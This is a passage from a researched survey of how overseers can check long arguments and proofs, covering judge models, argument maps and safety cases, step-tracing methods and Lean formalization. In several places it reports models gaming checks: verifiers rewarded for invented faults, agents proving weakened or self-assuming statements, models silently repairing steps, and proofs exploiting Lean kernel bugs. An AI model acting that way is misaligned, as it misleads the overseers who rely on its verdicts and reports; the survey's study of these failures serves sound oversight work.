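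The individual votes show that the misses were strongly correlated. All 241 votes were the same for 90 of the 200 arguments. The final verdict was wrong on 98 arguments. In 44 of those, some votes were right, but the right answer was not the most common. In the other 54, none of the 241 votes was right, so no way of counting them could have recovered the answer.

Stronger judges also gained little from repeated votes. Taking five votes instead of one raised GPT-5.4's exact accuracy on the university proofs from 75% to 76% but lowered its binary accuracy from 87% to 85.5%. On *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-20B did no better with up to 16 quick readings than with one, but it did much better with a single reading that used more reasoning.

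Varied instructions don't always work either. Wang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B act as 96 reviewers, each assigned to check validity, locate the error or look for counterexamples. This panel used more tokens than the 241 votes and reached an exact accuracy of 52%. Naik and colleagues' prompts worked on larger models that could often find the error when told how to look. If a model can't recognize an error under any instruction, the overseer needs a different kind of check, such as a proof assistant.

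### Checking the judge's report

Repeated checks are more useful when the overseer investigates every objection instead of counting votes. This might lead to the correct verdict on some of the 44 arguments where only a minority of votes were right, provided there is a way to tell real objections from invented ones.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to do this. Their verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fatally flawed. At first, a report in the right format earned this training reward:

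reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The reward formula does not include the list of faults. If an expert gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gave it 0 earned the full reward of 1, even if the fault it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of such reports. It judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. The researchers multiply the reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a correct score with an invented reason can earn nothing.

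The extra check raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality figures come from the meta-verifier, which the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from, so they may overstate the reports' quality.

The same idea can label new proofs without people. The verifier reads a proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each report of a fault several times. A report is upheld if most of these checks confirm it. If enough of the reports that give the lowest score are upheld, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault is upheld, the proof counts as sound. If the evidence is mixed, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

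For the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 readings or it had made 16 rounds of revisions. Experts then read the best proofs and judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Passing all 64 readings is weaker evidence than it appears, because an error that the model cannot detect will pass every reading.

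A newer automated verifier, in *TCS-BENCH* (2026), checks proofs of results from recent theoretical computer science papers and agrees with experts more than 90% of the time. This agreement rate does not show what share of flawed proofs the verifier misses. By the verifier's count, the best system solves 71% of the tasks. If the verifier wrongly accepted flawed proofs in 10% of the tasks and made no other mistakes, 39% of the system's proofs would be flawed, and the verifier would have missed about a quarter of those.

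Researchers already use such audits on proofs too long for a person to read quickly. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) presents a proof of more than 80 pages, found in about three days with GPT-5.6 Sol. AI agents searched for counterexamples to its intermediate claims, and some claims were dropped as a result. A collaborator then ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. Liu treats agreement among the agents as a reason for further checking, not as proof, and calls the paper preliminary because no person has yet checked every line.

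### Errors outside mathematics

Judges face a different difficulty in fields where experts often disagree. Recchia and colleagues collected long arguments in medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar, and had specialists mark the errors. They measured how well other specialists, or in one case a single original annotator, could find those errors.

| Field and human checker | Errors missed | False alarms | Real fault correctly described |
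|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical questions, one clinician | 56% | 8% | 34% |
| Law, one lawyer | 18% | 4% | 59% |
| Surgery, majority of three clinicians | 10% | 9% | 85% |
| Lojban, one expert | 13% | 1% | 87% |

The medical row covers whole answers and the other rows cover single sentences, so they are not directly comparable. The models tested date from early 2025 or before. Nearly all of them beat the clinician on the medical questions, but all fell well short of the expert in Lojban. GPT-4o came close to the best models at telling flawed answers from sound ones in medicine and science, but was much worse at identifying the flaw. A language model compared descriptions of each flaw to determine whether they matched, which adds some uncertainty to these results.

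The hardest test used explanations that reached the right verdict about a computer program for a wrong reason. Human programmers described the real fault in only 26% of these explanations, compared with 60% of those with a wrong verdict, and the models also did worse. Both people and models seem less likely to find a bad step when it leads to a right conclusion.

### Critiques for a human reader

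An overseer can use a model's objections as suggestions instead of accepting its verdict. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI test of this approach. People looked for faults in summaries of stories and articles, with or without eight critiques written by a model. Some of the summaries contained a fault that their writers had planted and made hard to detect.

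| For summaries with planted faults | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults missed | 73% | 55% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques did not noticeably change how long people took. People raised more objections overall, and the share that were valid hardly fell, so the number of invalid objections rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could identify poor answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them, which limits how much a critique can convey.

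Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic for code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and for naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would not have made alone. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

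## Argument maps, drawn by people and by machines

A judge model that silently repairs an argument adds a premise missing from the text. An argument map makes such additions visible because whoever draws it has to write down every premise, stated or not. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, describe mapping as diagramming an argument's logical structure. The map is usually a tree of boxes with the conclusion at the top. It resembles the dependency graph of a proof, but it also shows unstated premises and objections.

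### Drawing a map

Suppose the report on the county's bridges also contains this passage:

> The county should replace Ferry Bridge this year. It carries 20,000 vehicles a day, but its design limit is 15,000. Inspectors also found rust on its main cables. Some residents object that the county cannot afford a new bridge, but the state will pay half the cost.

The mapper writes the conclusion at the top and lists the reasons under it, then decides which premises support the conclusion only in combination. Neither traffic figure shows on its own that the bridge is overloaded, so the two belong to one reason. The rust is a separate reason, because it would support the conclusion even if traffic were light. The mapper then adds any premise that the reasoning needs but the text leaves out, and attaches the objections and replies.

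- The county should replace Ferry Bridge this year.
  - Because:
    - Ferry Bridge carries 20,000 vehicles a day.
    - Its design limit is 15,000 vehicles a day.
    - Unstated: the county should replace any overloaded bridge this year.
  - Because:
    - Inspectors found rust on the main cables.
    - Unstated: the rust is too severe to repair.
  - However:
    - The county cannot afford a new bridge.
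      - However: the state will pay half the cost.

The conclusion needs at least one of the two unstated premises, and the passage supports neither. The county might be able to strengthen the bridge or divert lorries, and the rust may be slight. Mapping the earlier argument about Mill Bridge also shows that it needs an unstated premise, that every bridge more than 50 years old is on the repair list. This premise reverses what the report says.

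These conventions come from *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), which also uses dashed borders for unstated premises. The students in that study often drew premises that work together as separate reasons, or the reverse, and left out important assumptions. Twardy (2004) reports the same confusion in *Argument maps improve critical thinking* and found that maps made it easier to see and correct. This matters in an audit because if a map showed the two traffic figures as separate reasons, a reader who refuted one would think that the other still supported the conclusion.

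### Toulmin's scheme and Goal Structuring Notation

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a scheme that gives each part of an argument a name.

| Part | In the argument about Ferry Bridge |
|---|---|
| Claim | The county should replace the bridge this year. |
| Grounds, the facts offered | Traffic exceeds the design limit. |
| Warrant, the rule that leads from the grounds to the claim | The county should replace overloaded bridges. |
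| Backing, the support for the warrant | None given |
| Qualifier, the strength of the claim | None given, though "probably" would be one |
| Rebuttal, the exceptions | Unless the county can strengthen the bridge |

An auditor who fills in the table finds the weak link at the warrant, which has no backing.

Engineers use a different format, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate in its intended setting. Rectangles contain goals, the claims to be established, and circles contain evidence such as test reports. A third shape contains the strategy, which explains how the lower goals together establish the one above. A safety case for a bridge might have the top goal "the bridge is safe to open" and the strategy "deal with each known hazard in turn", with one goal per hazard below it. Because the strategy has its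 own box, a reviewer can ask whether the list of hazards is complete.

### What training in mapping does

Most research on mapping has asked whether it teaches people to reason. Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, combined 52 studies of undergraduates who took a multiple-choice test of critical thinking before and after a period of study. She expressed each gain as an effect size:

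d = (average score after − average score before) / standard deviation

A d of 0.5 means that the average student's score rose by half a standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely students' scores vary. The figures below are all for one semester, and one study could supply several results.

| Course | Results | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, with mapping | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
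| The same, counting only courses with a lot of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, without mapping | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Critical thinking in another department | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Philosophy without critical thinking | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Other subjects without critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

Students in the mapping courses gained about twice as much as those in similar courses without maps. But the courses had different students and teachers, so the maps may not account for the whole difference. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, cites another meta-analysis, of 117 studies, which concluded that how critical thinking is taught makes a considerable difference. He is also not neutral, since he teaches with maps and conceived and supervised Álvarez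 Ortiz's project.

Cullen and colleagues added a control group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped excerpts from philosophy papers. The 56 control students were also first-years, many of whom had wanted to take the seminar but did not get a place. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) at the start and 85 days later. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time and control students got 0.5 more, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The seminar students had started slightly lower, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage to 1.5 questions. A grader who did not know which group each writer was in also gave the seminar students' essays higher marks.

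The students chose the seminar rather than being randomly assigned to it, and the control group didn't take an equally intensive course in analysing arguments without diagrams. Cullen and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the gain came from the maps. They also give a reason to doubt the larger effects in the meta-analysis. Many earlier mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, and when students took both tests, their gains on the LSAT questions were about a third as large as their gains on the California test.

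Mapping arguments by hand is slow. A three-hour seminar usually covered three or four excerpts, so groups of two or three students spent 45 to 60 minutes on each, including discussion and help from instructors. Students spent another five and a half hours a week on mapping exercises at home. At that pace, mapping an argument of several hundred steps would probably take days.

Both studies measured how well people reason after training, but an overseer needs to know how many errors a reader finds in a particular text when given a map of it.

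### Looking for errors with a diagram

Few studies have tested this directly. The closest is *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which analysed results from 125 students at two US universities. Each student checked ten solutions to grade-school word problems, nine of which contained a planted error, and named the faulty step. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. In the graph format, boxes held the quantities and arrows showed the operations connecting them.

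| Format | Right verdict | Right step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive, code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdicts are a poor measure, because a student who rejected all ten solutions would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. The figures for naming the step are more informative. Students with the graph did 19 percentage points better than those with plain text, but students with the other two interactive formats had most of that advantage too, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. All three colour-coded the quantities and summarized the problem, which the plain text did not, so the benefit may have come largely from these aids.

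Reading times did not differ significantly between any two formats. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for verdicts, steps and times, which is probably a copying error and makes the analysis harder to trust.

The task was also much easier than a real audit. Each solution had four to seven steps, and a model built the graphs from solutions whose steps and errors were already labelled. The graphs could not represent unstated premises or objections. No comparable experiment seems to exist for full argument maps of long prose arguments, so the effect of such maps on a reader's miss rate is unknown.

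### Faults in real safety cases

Reviews of safety cases show what trained readers can find in a map, though without a comparison group. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) report that two of them independently read three published safety cases, chosen because their layout let people without specialist knowledge follow the argument. Two of the cases concerned European air traffic and used GSN. The reviewers read only the diagrams from these, nine pages from one and two from the other. The third case was 22 pages of bulleted prose about a store for radioactive waste.

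| Safety case | Faults found by A | Faults found by B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Air traffic control across the whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The reviewers later agreed that one of the three supposed faults in the waste case was sound reasoning. They also found this case the most convincing, although it was the only one without a diagram. Three such different arguments are weak evidence about whether diagrams help, but the other two still had faults after being drawn in GSN.

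One claim in the aircraft case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of the four premises beneath it were only that someone had specified parts of the training programme. In a diagram, a reviewer can compare each premise directly with the claim it is supposed to support. The argument about the whole airspace was that it was safe because each region was safe. Both reviewers noticed that this left out what happens when controllers hand an aircraft from one region to the next.

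On the aircraft case, however, the reviewers agreed on little. Of the 29 faults, 15 were instances of the same weak inference, which B flagged every time and A stopped flagging after the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 15 distinct faults, of which A found 12 and B found 4. The repeated inference was the only fault both found. A had more training in logic, which may explain part of the gap, but an overseer relying on B alone would have missed 11 of the 15.

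Greenwell and colleagues drew up a checklist of 33 fallacies in eight groups, such as circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and omission of key evidence. They planned controlled trials to test whether it made reviewers more accurate. They left out errors of formal logic, including reversed conditions, because software can check purely deductive arguments, so the checklist would not help with Step 5 of the proof about primes.

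### Recording reasons for doubt

A tidy diagram can make an argument look stronger than it is. Engineers draw a safety case to show that their system is safe, and GSN has a place for evidence supporting each goal. A reviewer who sees evidence under every box may conclude that the argument is complete. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, add that people review these arguments by hand and that their expertise is expensive, which limits how many doubts reviewers will raise.

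One response is to record defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, on the map itself. A defeater can attack three things:

- A premise: the traffic count for Ferry Bridge took place during a holiday week.
- The link between premises and conclusion: the county could strengthen the bridge instead of replacing it.
- The conclusion: the county plans to close the road next year anyway.

Each defeater stays open until someone answers it with evidence or changes the argument, so the overseer can see which doubts remain. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters from real cases, which could give reviewers a list of doubts to consider. Defeaters are useful only if someone thinks of them, and the person who drew the map may be the least likely to, so an overseer could ask a second person or a different model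 to look for them.

### Checking each step against its premises

A model can map at least which steps depend on which much faster than a person can. In Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains (PARC), Mukherjee and colleagues have a model link each step to its premises and then check the step using only those premises. PARC keeps the original wording of the steps, whereas other methods rewrite an argument into self-contained modules.

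The model can list all the premises of a step in one query, or it can check each pair of steps to see whether the earlier one is a premise of the later. For 200 steps, the first approach takes about 200 queries and the second 19,900. The first approach was also more accurate, because the pairwise one tended to include premises of premises. On four sets of mathematics problems, GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the premises, and 69% to 86% of those it listed were correct. Missing a premise does more harm than listing an extra one, because a sound step may then look unjustified.

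The checking has three stages:

1. The model looks for mathematical errors in the step alone.
2. It decides whether the step follows from its listed premises.
3. A program goes through the graph and marks every sound step that depends on a bad one.

At the second stage, a model checking Step 5 of the proof about primes would be given only Step 4, that the product is a multiple of 4. Without Step 3, which mentions consecutive even numbers, it would have less material for a silent repair. If the model rejected Step 5, the program would then mark Steps 7 and 8 but not Step 6.

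Mukherjee and colleagues compared this procedure with a prompt that showed the model all the earlier steps. The table shows the share of steps each model labelled correctly in solutions to grade-school problems that reached wrong answers.

| Kind of step | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 88.8% |
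| Bad in itself | 48.2% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Sound, but based on a bad step | 13.2% | 44.9% | 12.0% | 57.5% |

The largest gains are in the last row, where the program handles the rest once the model has found the bad step. For steps that are bad in themselves, the gain was 7 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama, but false alarms also increased. At these rates, in an argument of 200 steps, 2 of them bad, GPT-4o would wrongly flag about 12 steps and Llama about 22. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, became less accurate overall on competition problems when given only the premises. In solutions with right answers, it correctly labelled 51% of the steps, compared with 91% when given all the earlier steps.

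These are 2024 models, and another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they disagreed with 5 of its error labels. Planted errors were also easier for models than natural ones, which a model makes unaided. Given only the premises, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with planted errors and 65% in those with natural errors. Experiments that rely on planted errors, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, may therefore overstate how well a method will work on real arguments.

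### Maps of long traces

*When the Chain Breaks* finds premises with PARC's method and displays the result as an interactive diagram, ReasonDiag. It tests the fact and logic checks behind the diagram on 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. The system missed 20% of the bad sentences, compared with 34% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt, but only 31% of its flags were right, compared with 43% for GPT-5. The paper accepts this trade-off because a user can dismiss a false flag after a short check, while a missed error may send the user back through the whole trace.

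Sixteen people then used the diagram in sessions of about 50 minutes, which included an introduction and two traces. In one trace, a 97-step calculation, a mathematics student selected the final answer, followed the red links back, and reached a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. In the other, a participant saw that the model had first given a baseball statistic with "I'm not sure" and then, a few steps later, treated it as an established fact without new evidence.

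The participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but no group worked from plain text, so the ratings do not show that the diagram helped them find more errors than they would have without it. They also complained of clutter. When one step supports many others, the lines overlap so much that readers cannot tell which boxes they connect. A map of a long argument may therefore be easier to use if it shows only the steps that lead to one chosen conclusion.

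### From the visible error back to its source

A problem in an argument may become visible well after the mistake that caused it. Suppose a report misreads a town's 40,000 residents as 40,000 households and estimates that they use 12 million litres of water a day. The report then states, correctly, that the waterworks supplies 5 million litres a day and has never run short. A reader will probably first notice a problem at this last statement, although the mistake is in the number of households.

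*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a method called PRO for tracing such contradictions back to their source. A model checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest problem that remains is where the error becomes visible.

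PRO then has the model propose up to five steps that might have caused the problem, rewrite each one, and test whether the new version fits the steps around it. The model compares the candidates and names one as the source. In the water example, changing "households" to "residents" would remove the contradiction, while rewriting the sentence about the waterworks would mean denying a fact.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with PARC, with a single reading of the whole solution, and with GoV, which groups steps into blocks and checks them in order. They ran each method with four models. The figures below are the four models' average results on 400 grade-school solutions from ProcessBench and 450 medical explanations, half of which contained a planted error.

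| Method | School: sound solutions rejected | School: right step named | Medical: sound explanations rejected | Medical: right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 9% | 65% | 22% | 25% |
| PARC | 17% | 67% | 19% | 26% |
| GoV | 5% | 72% | 23% | 26% |
| PRO | 7% | 74% | 30% | 37% |

PARC was barely better here than a single reading at naming the first error, which makes its original results less convincing. PRO's advantage was small on the school problems and larger on the medical explanations, where it also rejected more explanations that were sound. It still failed to name the right step in 63% of the flawed medical explanations.

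One of these was about a 10-year-old with type 1 diabetes. The planted error was an unsupported causal claim in Step 2. Steps 3 and 4 were plausible, but Step 5 mentioned "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug. GoV flagged Step 5 and PRO flagged Step 2. An overseer would want both flags, because correcting Step 2 would not remove the false statement in Step 5.

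Tracing back seems to help more as arguments get longer. On artificial arithmetic problems, PRO scored 98% against GoV's 99% at the smallest size, and 57% against 47% at the largest. Both methods' scores fell by more than 40 points between the two sizes.

Removing the final comparison of candidates cut one model's share of correctly named steps on the school problems from 68% to 45%, below the 56% it achieved with none of PRO's additions. The extra checks evidently produce many suspected errors that then need sorting out.

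PRO also assumes that each step leads to the next, but in a long argument this is often false. Step 6 of the proof about primes does not use Step 5, so asking whether Step 5 supports Step 6 doesn't test Step 5. With a dependency graph, the model could test Step 5 against Step 7, which uses it.

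## Translating the whole argument for a proof assistant

A proof assistant checks each step of an argument by fixed rules, whereas judge models and argument maps rely on the judgment of a model or a person, either of which can overlook a fault. Someone first translates the whole argument into the proof assistant's language, and the software accepts it only if every step follows. Until recently this translation took specialists years, but language models now do most of it. The overseer no longer has to check the steps, but does have to check that the translation means the same as the original.

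### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes it as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and uses it mainly for its library, Mathlib. The library has over two million lines of curated code and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good part of what graduate students learn.

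In many programming languages, every value has a type. The number 7 has the type "integer", and the language rejects a program that puts text where an integer belongs. Lean treats mathematics the same way. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by confirming that the object has the required type.

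Suppose a county has a budget of c and is comparing two plans that cost a and b, where a is no greater than b. Each plan also carries a fee of 5. A careless writer argues:

1. Since a ≤ b, we have a + 5 ≤ b + 5.
2. Subtracting both sides from c gives c − (a + 5) ≤ c − (b + 5).

The second inequality is the wrong way round, because the cheaper plan leaves at least as much money. Here is the argument in Lean:

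```
theorem money_left (a b c : Int) (h : a ≤ b) :
    c - (a + 5) ≤ c - (b + 5) := by
  have h1 : a + 5 ≤ b + 5 := by omega
  exact Int.sub_le_sub_left h1 c
```

The first two lines state the theorem, which takes three integers and a proof, h, that a ≤ b. The third line states the argument's first step and proves it with `omega`, a procedure for simple integer arithmetic, and Lean accepts it. The last line applies a library theorem about subtracting both sides of an inequality from the same number, and Lean reports a type mismatch. The library theorem proves c − (b + 5) ≤ c − (a + 5), but the theorem being proved states the reverse. The error message shows where the bad step is and which inequality the writer should have written.

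Lean also rejects true steps if the translator has not supplied enough detail, so a rejection does not prove that a step is false. The counterexample a = 1, b = 2 and c = 10 does prove that the writer's second line is false, because the line becomes 4 ≤ 3.

Procedures like `omega` and the language models that write Lean code are complicated, but they do not have to be reliable. Each must produce a complete proof object, which the kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then accepts or rejects. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that users can export a proof and check it with independent software.

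### What acceptance guarantees

If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the statement. The formal proof then contains no invalid inferences, such as missing cases, reversed conditions, or terms that change meaning partway through. This holds for proofs of any length, because the kernel checks every step equally strictly.

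An overseer usually wants to rely on the prose version, however, and acceptance leaves several things open:

- whether the formal statement matches the one in the prose
- whether the proof is complete, with no placeholders or added axioms
- whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel
- whether the printed proof is the one that Lean checked

### Statement faithfulness

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. It gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is at least 3. The formal version can't be proved, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

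Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If a translator accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would hold trivially because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

Checking a statement can take minutes or be nearly impossible, depending on how many new definitions it needs. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the forum user skybrian quotes a Mathlib maintainer who received a 12-page machine-written counterexample to a question of Grothendieck's. He declined to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a file of 1,076 lines, which he checked in less than five minutes by reading the statement and compiling the proof. He could trust the definitions because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

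The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. The company Axiom says its system has proved it in Lean. The file with the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of machine-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that fix the theorem's meaning. Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. That is fairly good evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false, but weak evidence that it isn't accidentally too easy.

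Mismatches are common even in small projects. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind one personal website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

OpenAI's October 2026 release has the same problem on a larger scale. Xena reports that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but also gives a count of 290, which is 40%. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. About 250 manuscripts, or 35%, therefore have Lean code for the main result. The other 470 or so have no check on their main result except reading, compared with the 419 estimated earlier from OpenAI's figure.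 For many of the 250, nobody had yet systematically compared the Lean statement with the one in the paper.

Some Lean experts worry that haste will make this worse. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One reason for care is that every later statement that uses a wrong definition is also wrong.

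### Placeholders, added axioms and kernel bugs

Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof. It then treats the statement as proved, with a warning, so that the author can work on other parts first. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Both are easy to detect, because one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and `sorry` appears in the list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

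The overseer also has to compile the code rather than take the author's word that it compiles. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. The mathematician asked to examine it ran out of memory on his own machine, and could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran it in isolation because a Lean file can contain commands that delete the user's files.

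Kernel bugs are rare, but two became known in July 2026. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes one that a researcher found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let malicious code running alongside the kernel make the kernel accept a proof of anything. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended safeguard, which checks a proof against a separately written statement.

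The second bug also got past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` but relied on a fault in the kernel. The developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, released a fix an hour after receiving a bug report. According to *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the independent checker nanoda did not have the same fault. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this fault and a separate one in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed.

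People are unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a model trained to get Lean to accept its proofs might find one. It is therefore worth checking an important result with a second kernel and the latest version of Lean.

### The printed proof and the checked proof

The last gap matters most for locating errors. Suppose an overseer asks a model to formalize the earlier proof about primes. A line-by-line translation would fail at the reversed condition in Step 5. But a model that only has to get the theorem accepted can silently replace that step with a sound one, as judge models do. Lean would then accept the new proof, and the overseer might take this as confirmation that the printed proof was sound.

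In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks. One is to prove a fixed formal statement by any proof the assistant accepts. The other is to translate a written proof while preserving the meaning of every definition and step. Completing the first task does not verify the written proof. Their main example is OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still stands if the formal statement is right, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof has to check that step separately.

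Such mismatches may become more common. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean to confirm a result before they write a proof that people can follow. The written proof may then differ from the one that Lean checked.

OpenAI worked in a different order on ten results it released on 1 August 2026. A model produced the arguments, people wrote them up with a model's help, and the model then formalized them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, review 18 assessments of the ten chapters, but they took part in the reviewing and so are not independent of it. The Lean files had no placeholders in the main results, and no confirmed serious error remains in the assessments. But the files specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates both July fixes, so it would make sense to rerun them on a later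 version.

One assessment had reported a reversed condition in the chapter on quantum games that two players play many times at once. The condition in the printed lemma is:

(1 / (n − |D|)) × Σ P(not Wᵢ | W_D) > δ, summed over the rounds i outside D

Here n is the number of rounds, D is a set of rounds, W_D is the event that the players succeed in every round in D, and Wᵢ is the event that they succeed in round i. A bar over Wᵢ means "not", so the lemma concerns the average chance of failing in one of the other rounds. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, and the auditors read a condition about success. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and could even have supported a counterexample to it, but OpenAI had never written that formula.

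A revised version of the note, dated 25 August, withdrew the objection and found no confirmed error in the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki widened the scope to all ten results in September. The Lean certificate could not have settled the dispute by itself, because a formal proof can be correct even if the lemma contains a misprint. An overseer who gives text extracted from a PDF to a model should check any formula the model flags against the original page.

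Neither of the two assessments of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture found an error, but one recommended major revision because several analytic passages were too compressed to check. Part of the written argument remained unchecked even though Lean had accepted the formal theorem.

### A theorem behind MIP* = RE

Translating a whole argument can also serve as an audit of the printed text, if someone records every place where the translation and the text disagree. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for a proof of about a hundred pages.

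In the theorem MIP* = RE, a referee with limited computing power questions two provers with unlimited computing power, who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. The referee can verify any "yes" answer that a computer search would eventually find, such as that a given program halts. One part of the proof concerns a test of whether both provers are answering from the same simple polynomial. A gap in the analysis of an earlier test had affected several results, including the original proof of MIP* = RE, and researchers had designed a weaker test to replace the earlier one. The audit covered the proof that the weaker test works.

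The system, FormalFlow, coordinated AI agents as follows:

1. The human supervisors and the agents listed the paper's claims and their dependencies in a "blueprint" that linked each claim to a formal statement.
2. The agents wrote the formal statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.
3. They proved the statements one at a time, using Lean's error messages, while other agents compared the changes with the paper.
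4. If the formal and printed versions seemed to disagree, an agent filed a gap note, and a human supervisor decided what to change.

The agents often wrote proofs that Lean accepted but that did not prove what the paper claimed. One lemma requires certain matrices that are close to a given measurement. An early formal version omitted the closeness requirement, and an agent proved it with a one-by-one matrix unrelated to the measurement. An early version of the main theorem assumed its own conclusion, which made the proof trivial.

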